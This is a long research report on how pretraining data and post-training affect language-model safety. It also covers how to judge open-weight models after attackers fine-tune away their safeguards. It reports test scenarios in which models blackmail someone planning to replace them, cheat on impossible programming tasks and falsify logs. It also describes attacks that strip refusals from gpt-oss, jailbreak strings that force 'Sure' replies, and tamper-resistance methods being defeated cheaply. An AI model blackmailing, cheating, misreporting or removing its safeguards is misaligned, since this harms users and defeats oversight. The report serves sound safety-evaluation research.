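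Tice and colleagues also checked whether the effect of post-training would wear off. They trained the finished models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, all unrelated to safety. The models' rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, although earlier research by others had suggested that models tend to slide back towards what they learned in pretraining. But when the researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four started to behave badly on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. None of the four pretraining recipes consistently protected against it.

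All these rates come from two-option questions. The models were too weak for long tasks with tools, so nobody could check whether they would act the way they answered. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Developers of leading models now use it heavily.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

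OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post by Korbak and colleagues, filled in some of these gaps. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of the misaligned documents. The third skipped this step.

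OpenAI then trained all three models to reason, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question-answering with checkable answers. It left out safety training because that might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The resulting models were therefore helpful-only, and they scored about the same on science and programming tests.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the version with aligned documents did best, the one with no documents came second, and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions scored much higher, which left less room for a difference. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

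The ranking of the versions mostly disappeared on seven chat tests less closely related to the documents. One of these used real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which the next reply was likely to be deceptive. Others measured compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models and willingness to remove safety checks. The versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The version with aligned documents did better in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone who plans to replace it, while the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version with no documents on every chat test.

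OpenAI also ran agentic tests, in which the model takes actions over several steps. Some measured covert rule-breaking, and others gave the model impossible programming problems, so it could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three versions didn't differ significantly, but their ranking varied by test. The version with aligned documents, for instance, was best at not falsifying logs but worst at checking long documents honestly.

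This is discouraging for a developer who wants to predict how an agent will behave. From a multiple-choice score, the developer could have correctly predicted how the three versions would rank on more multiple-choice questions, but would have learned almost nothing about cheating on a programming task.

### Why the two studies disagree

OpenAI changed the model, the post-training and the tests at once, so its experiment can't show by itself which change mattered. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied such factors separately in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model's motive can be to follow a charter of fairness rules or to pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on documents about one of these motives, fine-tuned them on examples where both motives led to the same choice, then tested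 them on cases where the motives conflicted.

Scale is probably not the main explanation. When unambiguous examples were left out of fine-tuning, midtraining steered models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, and the only model it didn't affect had 4 billion. The amount of text also seems an unlikely cause. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues got large effects from a final stretch of training with 500 million tokens of invented documents. OpenAI's model may have needed more because it was presumably pretrained on far more text.

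The distance between the documents and the test explains more. OpenAI's three versions had the same post-training on every test, but their results followed the expected order only on tests close to the documents. Post-training can't have erased everything, since the close tests still showed differences. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the differences between their models on personality questionnaires.

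To measure the effect of distance directly, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The midtraining documents covered all seven. The models followed the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without midtraining on the charter documents. On the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents only described those two clauses and no longer demonstrated them.

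But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic got a benefit on tests that looked nothing like its documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about the company's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character it wants its models to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The documents explained principles and character, and weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. OpenAI had used documents about particular scenarios, so the content of the documents may matter more than how closely they resemble the test. But stories alone had a much weaker effect when Tice and colleagues used them in place of their scenario documents, perhaps because their model was too small to generalise from them.

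The type of post-training also seems to matter. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the gains survived reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving. According to a blog summary by ice-ice-bear (2026), that stage used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Geodesic, the research group behind the study by Tice and colleagues, objects that Anthropic didn't simulate reinforcement learning that works against good behaviour, and that it gave too little detail for others to replicate the work.

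Baines and colleagues compared training methods on a 26-billion-parameter model. When the model learned the task from examples, the charter documents raised charter-following choices by 34% over a control model. When it learned through reinforcement and answered without reasoning first, the difference was only 8%. With reasoning, the documents had a moderate effect, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. Reinforcement learning doesn't always erase what midtraining taught, so it can't be the only cause of the OpenAI result.

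Ordinary post-training can also overturn an early tendency by accident. The 110-billion-parameter model, midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it in 90% of conflicts. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of its 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13%. A commercial training set could easily contain that many examples rewarding the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning aimed at good behaviour may have an equally large effect in the other direction. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that training on realistic scenarios improved dozens of measures of aligned behaviour. If post-training is this powerful, a base-model score predicts ordinary behaviour only for models that will get much the same post-training as those on which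 the developer checked the score.

Asking a model about its values wouldn't have revealed the fall from 90% to 13%. In conversation, Baines and colleagues' two charter models knew the rules equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit. A test of ordinary behaviour therefore has to measure what the model does in a task.

Awareness of being tested could also affect the results. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI alignment might make a model better at recognising a test rather than better behaved. This would fit the finding that even misaligned documents raised some chat scores. OpenAI also offers a more innocent explanation that would fit, which is that reading about failures makes them easier for the model to notice and avoid. OpenAI didn't measure awareness, so its data can't separate the two. Anthropic used models that it had pretrained before publishing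 the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have remembered it, but they may still have suspected a test. The two-option questions are even more prone to this problem because they look so little like real work.

The evidence is strongest for distance, because OpenAI saw the effect appear and disappear within the same three models. The content of the documents and the type of post-training probably matter too, but no one has yet varied them separately in a model of commercial size.

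### How much of an early gain survives

Plaut offers a way to put a number on persistence. The study used 144 tasks with simulated tools and scored safety and helpfulness separately. Plaut trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first to be safer and then to be more helpful. Let S be a model after safety training only, H a model after helpfulness training only, and SH a model after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The persistence ratio is

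persistence = [safety(SH) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)].

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training at both of the training strengths tested, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 90% and 76% to 94%. Plaut had expected most of the gain to be lost, because other researchers had found that refusals wear off easily. In the opposite order, an average of only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training. Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak, which would also make safety look durable.

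Both stages are part of post-training, so the 84% is not an estimate of how much of a pretraining gain survives. The same idea can be applied to pretraining by comparing two pretraining recipes and dividing the gap between the finished models by the gap between their base models. The results below use figures from Tice and colleagues, with the model trained on ordinary web text as the point of comparison.

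| Change to the pretraining text | Share that lasted, no system prompt | Share that lasted, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples added | 61% | 81% |
| Most AI text removed | 30% | 70% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | Order reversed | Order reversed |

One sentence in the system prompt more than doubles the result for removing AI text, so a persistence figure means little unless the researchers also report the prompt. The ratio is also unstable when the base models barely differ, because its denominator is then close to zero.

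Calculating the ratio requires running the same test before and after post-training, which works for two-option questions. But base models are usually poor at the long, tool-based tasks in which agents do the most harm, so a developer often has no base-model gap to divide by. The developer can instead take a simpler measurement on the base model and check how well it correlates with the finished agent's behaviour across many models.

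## Which outcome matters when anyone can retrain the model?

When anyone can download a model and retrain it, safety tests should usually predict what the model can do for someone who has trained it to be harmful. The released version's refusal rate is a poor target because an attacker can remove the refusals. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as released, gave safe responses to 98% to 99% of the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, about as many as the hosted model o4-mini. But when OpenAI researchers trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero.

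Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report that experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They point out that developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training system. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals without lowering its scores on general science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking.

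One of the biology tests graded long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss model scored 0.0, but only because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored higher than the experts. A developer who used the released model's score as the target outcome would have given gpt-oss the safest possible rating despite its strong ability in the subject.

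The retrained model was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and stayed below the expert baseline even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, a more capable hosted model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in biology, which a model reaches when it can give novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the other three. The two models performed about equally on average across four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

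Retraining gpt-oss did little to improve its hacking. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a piece of software to find a hidden string. On harder challenges held back for testing, the retrained model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it still scored below the ordinary version of o3, which they used because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Every model scored 0% without hints when asked to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The released gpt-oss had never refused these hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

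OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. These results could understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. They also didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

The experiment also gave some evidence about that filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest, and showed no visible deficit against o4-mini. The two models differ in other ways, which could hide a small effect. Halving some of the data is also a much weaker measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*,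 and Casper and colleagues conclude from the contrast that the details of filtering may matter a lot. Still, a developer who used the amount of hazardous text removed as a base-model metric would have expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than it did.

### When every model fails, there is nothing to predict

If retraining removes the refusals from every model, no base-model metric can predict which models will refuse afterwards. Let x be a base-model metric and y the refusal rate after retraining, both measured on many models. Their correlation is

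r = cov(x, y) / [SD(x) × SD(y)],

where cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. When y is the same for every model, the covariance and SD(y) are both zero, so the correlation is undefined.

A real test would still show small differences between models, but most of them would be chance. Even a metric that tracked the true refusal rates perfectly could correlate with the measured rates only up to about

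highest expected r = √[true variance / (true variance + noise variance)].

In an invented example, models' true refusal rates after retraining average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If testers put 200 harmful requests to each model, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the highest expected correlation between a base-model test and the measured rates is 0.27. Before retraining, the same models might average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.97. Putting more requests to each model would reduce the noise, but differences of 0.2 points wouldn't affect a decision about whether to release a model.

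Scores at the bottom of a scale cause the same problem. Without hints, every model scored 0% on OpenAI's simulated networks, so those scores couldn't be used to test whether a base-model metric was predictive. Developers should check that an outcome varies across their models before looking for a metric that predicts it.

### Capability after the attack

Models that all comply after retraining can still differ in how much they know. Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) built a set of tools for testing open models before and after someone removes their safeguards. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

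accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × compliance with harmful requests.

A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly but complies with only 5% of harmful requests scores 3.5% when the two rates are multiplied. If fine-tuning raises its compliance to 100%, it scores 70%. Dombrowski and colleagues call this increase the safety gap, and they measured it in Meta's Llama models by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, so refusal rates are probably most misleading for the largest models.

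Once compliance is near 100%, the product of compliance and accuracy depends almost entirely on accuracy. Accuracy is measured on WMDP-Bio, the four-option test described earlier, so a fully compliant model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 25% by chance. Testers should compare models with that figure rather than with zero.

A base-model test of hazardous knowledge has a reasonable chance of predicting what a model can do after an attack. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in their biology model to the removal of refusals and to better use of a web browser, so the attack seems mainly to have exposed and supplemented what the model already knew. An attacker can give an open model a search tool, so a test that forbids searching could overstate the protection that comes from missing facts.

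Larger and better-trained models tend to score higher on tests of almost any subject. A test of general knowledge might therefore predict hazardous capability well across models of very different sizes, but not help choose between two pretraining datasets for the same model. A fair trial of the metric should compare models of similar general ability, as Wallace and colleagues tried to do with gpt-oss and o4-mini.

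### How much work it takes to remove a safeguard

Developers could instead measure how much an attacker has to spend before a safeguard fails. Let Y(b) be Y_open, the worst-case harm score, for an attacker's budget of b, and let h be the score at which testers say that the safeguard has failed. Then the cost to failure is

T = the smallest b for which Y(b) ≥ h.

A test can also measure how much retraining an attacker needs to reach a set level of harm. This uses the same curve as a test of capability after attack, which measures the harm reached after a set amount of retraining. Measuring the retraining needed can separate models that all fail eventually. If one model fails after 50 training steps and another after 5,000, a capability test that allows 10,000 steps may give them the same score.

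Some models won't have failed when testers reach their largest budget. The testers then know only that T is greater than that budget. Statisticians call such a result censored, as they do when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. Suppose three models fail after 50, 200 and 400 steps, and two others survive all 10,000 steps. Averaging only the three failures gives 217 steps but ignores the two most resistant models. Counting the survivors as failures at 10,000 steps gives an average of 4,130, which mostly reflects when the testers stopped. The median avoids both problems because it is 400 steps however long the survivors would have lasted.

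Testers can judge a base-model metric on such data by counting the pairs of models in which the one with the worse base-model score failed first. The five models make ten pairs, but only nine are usable because nobody knows which of the two survivors would have failed first. The share of usable pairs that the metric puts in the right order is called the concordance index. A metric no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

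A model can also withstand an attack because it is too weak to reach the harm threshold, no matter how much anyone trains it. Testers can check for this by attacking a model of the same size that had ordinary pretraining and no special safeguards. If that model never reaches the threshold either, the threshold is too high to test the safeguard.

Researchers have no agreed unit for the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, compute and effort, and models can rank differently depending on which is used. The number of steps depends on how much text the attacker uses in each one. Tokens are easier to compare, but the computing resources needed to process them vary by model. For example, gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so it needs less arithmetic per token than some much smaller models, though much more memory. Money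 is easiest to interpret, but prices change, so testers should also record the tokens and the hardware.

Independent tests of training methods meant to resist tampering have been discouraging. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attacked the methods, the best result known to Casper and colleagues was resistance to only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This may be partly because developers train a model against a narrow set of attacks, so a different learning rate or dataset can defeat the protection.

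Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. So although T varies between today's methods, it varies mostly by amounts that hardly any attacker would notice. Using a base-model metric to predict which of two models fails at $5 and which at $20 would be of little use. The cost to failure is more informative when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, which can take longer to restore.

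### Added risk over models already available

A dangerous capability matters less if attackers can already get it from another open model. Let t be the date of release. Then the risk that model m adds is

added risk = Y_open(m) − the highest Y_open of any open model available at t.

OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than it had for earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most of the tests at least one of the others came close. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

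The researchers didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Their estimate of added risk is therefore too high, if anything, which is the safer error. It could still mislead someone comparing gpt-oss with a rival, because only gpt-oss was attacked this way.

The answer also depends on which other open models are available at the time. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while the tests were under way, and OpenAI then judged both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The release looked less risky because the alternatives had improved, although gpt-oss was no safer.

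Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. If each of ten successive releases scored two points above the best model before it, each would add little, but together they would raise the available capability by 20 points. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

The baseline could also be internet search, since an attacker could use that instead of another open model. Zhang describes a trial published in March 2026 in which novices did biosecurity tasks with either several leading language models or internet search. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. A trial like this measures how much models help real people, but few developers could repeat it for every candidate model.

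Added risk has little advantage over capability after attack for judging a base-model metric. If a developer compares all its candidate models with the same rivals on the same date, the formula subtracts the same number from every score, so the correlation with the metric doesn't change. If the developer records any negative result as "no added risk", many models may score zero, and lack of variation is again a problem. If the models came out on different dates, the correlation will partly reflect how quickly the rivals were improving. It seems better to judge the metric on absolute capability after attack, and to compare a model with its rivals when deciding whether to release it.

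### How large an attacker to assume

Published assumptions about attackers differ greatly. Zhang collected descriptions from the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The company Magic gave the most specific description, a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Zhang also cites a scale from the research organisation RAND that includes a much weaker attacker, one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

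With open weights, the most capable attacker willing to share an altered model matters more than the typical attacker. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four groups: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional engineering teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Testers should therefore assume that any safeguard a professional team can remove will be missing for everyone else. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits who can run an altered copy privately.

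The budgets worth testing also have an upper limit, because an attacker who could train an equally capable model from scratch wouldn't need the released one. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to OpenAI. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would be about $4.2 million, not counting data, staff and failed attempts. The computing budget of OpenAI's seven-figure attacker was not far below this limit, so it seems a sensible worst case.

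A small budget is also worth testing. When outside reviewers of OpenAI's method asked about attackers with few resources, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about them but left estimates of their costs for later. Results at several budgets would show whether a safeguard that can't stop a company can still stop an individual, and at which budgets the models differ. The developer should choose the budget based on the threat rather than pick the one where the models differ most just to give the metric something to predict. If the models don't differ at the budget the threat implies, the developer needs another outcome.

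Judging a metric is also expensive, because it requires attacks on many models. At $1 million each, attacking 40 models would cost $40 million. A developer could run a cheap standard attack on all of them and the full attack on a few, to check that both attacks rank those few in the same order. The gpt-oss results suggest this might work, since removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gain in biology, while further training in hacking achieved little. But this evidence comes from one model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning before the attack.

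### When ordinary fine-tuning is the better target

Most people who fine-tune an open model aren't attackers, but they may weaken its safeguards without noticing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating all open models as one category, because the most downloaded ones differ widely in capability and risk. For a model that is too weak to help much with a serious attack, this accidental damage is probably the more useful outcome to predict. Companies that build products on open models would also find that prediction useful, whatever the models' capability.

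The effects of fine-tuning on safety vary a lot. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested public models that other people had fine-tuned from two small instruction-trained models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen. On a combined score for refusing harmful requests, the eight Llama versions averaged 4.9 points below the original. One scored 14.2 points below it, and another scored 6.2 points above it. Two versions made for calling software functions lost 1.1 and 5.7 points. The Qwen versions did not become less safe on average, and their main problem was refusing harmless requests too often.

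The Llama average overstates the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, because Han and Takahashi included the base model from before instruction training as one of the eight. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. They also chose some deliberately unsafe versions. A version whose makers had tried to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original, so either the original refused little or the combined score doesn't measure refusals well.

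For a base-model metric, the target outcome could be the average harm score over a realistic range of fine-tuning tasks:

Y_benign(m) = the average of h(m after fine-tuning on task d) over tasks d that ordinary users choose.

Han and Takahashi's results suggest that testers would need many tasks. Excluding the base model, safety changes in the Llama group have a standard deviation of about 6 points. With that much spread and a separate random sample of tasks for each model, testers would need about 65 fine-tuned versions of each model to detect a three-point difference reliably (5% significance and 80% power). Using the same tasks on both models would probably reduce the number, because some tasks are likely to weaken any model's safeguards more than others.

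The average doesn't show how bad the worst task is, which matters to anyone who chooses that task. Testers could report a high percentile alongside the average. They should also record unnecessary refusals, because otherwise a fine-tuned model that refuses nearly everything would look like a success.

### Which developers report fine-tuning tests

Few developers of open models have published tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with such a test, and none of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Developers may have done work they didn't publish, but unless they publish the results, outsiders have to run the attacks themselves to calculate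 any of the outcomes above.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its method before release. The research non-profit METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. Among other changes, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that used procedures not available online, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training.

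There are some signs of change in 2026. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, was among the developers whose 2025 reports didn't mention tampering tests. It has since co-written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the two now call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release. By their account, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether those evaluations included adversarial fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether Z.AI followed its own recommendation.

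## Does the choice of outcome change which model looks safer?

Yes, and the choice of outcome sometimes reverses the models' safety ranking. The clearest evidence comes from two research groups that each pretrained several models on different data and tested each model in several ways. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared removing hazardous biology from the pretraining text with suppressing it afterwards. The two approaches looked about equally safe when an attacker could only write prompts, but differed greatly in how safe they looked once the attacker could retrain the model. Sam and colleagues varied when safety-minded text entered pretraining, and the best timing depended on the stage at which they tested the model and on how it generated its answers.

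### Removing hazardous text or suppressing what it taught

O'Brien and colleagues needed a way to find hazardous documents among more than 400 million without using much compute. They had a language model extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% in midtraining. Their weak filter was the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed suspect documents to a small classifier that restored some, so only 5% were removed.

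For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-training method, to the model pretrained on unfiltered text. Circuit breaking trains the model to keep its original activations on harmless passages, while pushing its activations on harmful passages in a direction unrelated to the original one so that the model can no longer use them normally. The researchers also tried adding latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

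Filtering worked well before any attack. On hazardous biology questions with the answer options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, compared with 24.4% for the strong filter and 26.8% for the weak one. Random guessing would score 25%. With the options visible, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered models scored 35.4% and 34.0%. Filtering did little harm to general performance, as the average on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

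The table compares filtering with circuit breaking on the same kind of biology questions, where a lower score is safer.

| Test | Filtered pretraining text | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, options visible | Lower than the unfiltered model | Slightly lower still |
| Direct questions, options hidden | About chance | Slightly higher |
| 16 solved questions placed in the prompt | Lower than the unfiltered model | Lower still |
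| A prompt prefix found by automated search | Lower on average | Higher on average |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Rises, but stays below the unfiltered model | Returns to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change | Quickly stops working |
| A passage with the answer placed in the prompt | Close to the unfiltered model | Stays low (tested on filtered models) |
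| Fine-tuning and a passage with the answer | Fails | Fails (tested on filtered models) |

Circuit breaking and filtering each do better on some of the prompt tests, by modest margins. Someone planning a hosted release could reasonably choose circuit breaking, because it works on a model that already exists. Filtering requires pretraining again, and O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. For an open release, circuit breaking on its own would be a bad choice, because it fails even when a user fine-tunes the model on Wikipedia articles for reasons unrelated to biology.

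O'Brien and colleagues did no instruction tuning, so the biology score before any attack is a base-model metric. With the answer options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the filtered ones. Post-training the unfiltered model with circuit breaking nearly closed this gap under prompt attacks, but fine-tuning reopened it. The base-model score therefore predicted the result of fine-tuning much better than the result of prompt attacks.

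That comparison is not quite a fair test of the metric, because only one of the two models got a safeguard after pretraining. The researchers also applied circuit breaking to filtered models. The combination resisted the solved-question prompts and direct tampering with activations better than either method alone, and did about as well on the other tests. So a base model with less hazardous knowledge may keep some advantage even under prompt attacks, if both models get the same post-training.

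A result on the passage test can be good or bad depending on how the model is released. A filtered model's ability to use a passage it is given is a weakness in an open-weight release but could be useful in a hosted one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could keep sensitive biology in a database that only trusted users can access, with little of it in the model itself.

### What the fine-tuning attack cost

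At an assumed $4 an hour for each of the two Nvidia H200 processors, the 17-hour attack would cost about $136. The fine-tuning text was far more expensive to produce. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers that the WMDP-Bio team had collected, and that team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions for biology and other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues think a good fine-tuning collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Even at $20,000, the text would cost almost 150 times as much as the computing.

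Stating an attacker's budget only in training steps or processor hours would leave out most of that expense. O'Brien and colleagues expect the supply of good text to be the bottleneck, perhaps more so for dangerous material than for the fairly harmless papers they used. They also say nobody has a good understanding of how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the damage it does.

It's hard to know how long the bottleneck would last. The papers came from PubMed, a public database, so the effort went into selecting them. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label 75,000 web documents to train their own classifier, and an attacker could sort papers in much the same way. A developer's filter also produces a set of rejected documents that would be useful to an attacker, which is why the researchers kept theirs private.

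O'Brien and colleagues count filtering as tamper-resistant if the attacked model still scores below the unfiltered one. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and hope only that it holds against attackers who have little data. Their test favored the attacker in one respect, because the attacker's papers included those that experts had used to write the test questions. A real attacker might have only less relevant text.

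### How far the biology results go

The experiment's main weakness is that the unfiltered model had little biology knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once that model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. With the options hidden, it scored only 11 points above guessing, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from related science that the filter left in. The researchers name larger models as the obvious next step.

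The lack of instruction tuning also limits what we can learn from the prompt attacks. These models had never learned to refuse, so the attacks measured only whether a prompt could bring out knowledge. A developer of a hosted assistant also needs to know whether a prompt can get past a refusal.

Multiple-choice scores may also partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Tampering with activations raised the filtered models' scores a good deal when the options were visible but not when they were hidden, and the researchers suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for answering such questions. In another experiment, they had a language model rewrite biology papers to make the advanced facts wrong, then added the rewritten papers to midtraining in the hope of confusing the model being trained. Scores on the hazardous questions often rose, although the papers can't have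 taught the right answers if the rewriting worked. Some of the filtered models' gains under adversarial fine-tuning could also come from getting better at multiple-choice questions.

The weakly filtered model does seem to know less biology, though, because familiarity with the test doesn't explain the original gap. To check whether that model had just lacked practice, the researchers trained it and the unfiltered model on 98,764 ordinary multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten.

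These results come from very thorough filtering. OpenAI's much lighter filtering for gpt-oss produced no visible deficit in biology, so a developer can't assume that every filter will have lasting effects.

### When safety text enters pretraining

Sam and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They used the same safety data as Maini and colleagues, which included rewritten web pages and refusal dialogues. One model got this data from the start. Two others were trained only on safe text at first and got the safety data later, one after 20% of pretraining and the other after 60%. The fourth never got it, so filtering was its only safety measure.

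In the main version of the experiment, the researchers also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful documents, so the model learned to predict the tag when text was turning harmful. SafeBeam, a safer way of generating answers, uses these predictions. It develops ten continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Ordinary sampling ignores the tag and picks each token at random from the ten most likely.

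The table gives the starting point that led to the fewest harmful answers.

| Model tested | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on mathematics | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model under optimised jailbreaks | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

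To jailbreak each model, the researchers searched for a string of characters that would make that model begin its answer with "Sure". Under SafeBeam, starting the safety data at 0% was best in every test without an attack, but clearly worse than starting later when the researchers added these strings.

Sam and colleagues conclude that safety data should enter pretraining early. This is a fair summary, since the model that never got the data had the worst base-model result and the clearest differences came after benign fine-tuning. But "early" could mean 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining, and a developer has to pick one. With ordinary sampling, 20% is best or joint best wherever the timing matters. With SafeBeam, the choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about plain harmful requests or optimised ones.

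Which column to read depends on how the model is released. A host can make its model use SafeBeam and replace any answer containing the tag with a standard refusal. People who download the weights can generate text however they like, so the developer of an open model should use the results from ordinary sampling. The jailbreak result with SafeBeam is harder to match to either kind of release. Finding the string requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has the weights would turn SafeBeam off. A customer of a hosted model would have to find a string on another model and hope that it also worked on the hosted one, which is a different attack from the one Sam and colleagues ran.

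The best model in the experiment depends on which of two base-model metrics is used. Models that first saw tagged data 20% or 60% of the way through training produced the fewest harmful completions under ordinary sampling. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell safe from harmful web text using only the activations in the base model's last layer. It separated the two best for the model trained with tagged data from the start (0%). The classifier result matches the SafeBeam results without an attack but not under optimised jailbreaks. Choosing the 60% model by its completions would have worked well for the instruction-tuned test and less well after benign fine-tuning.

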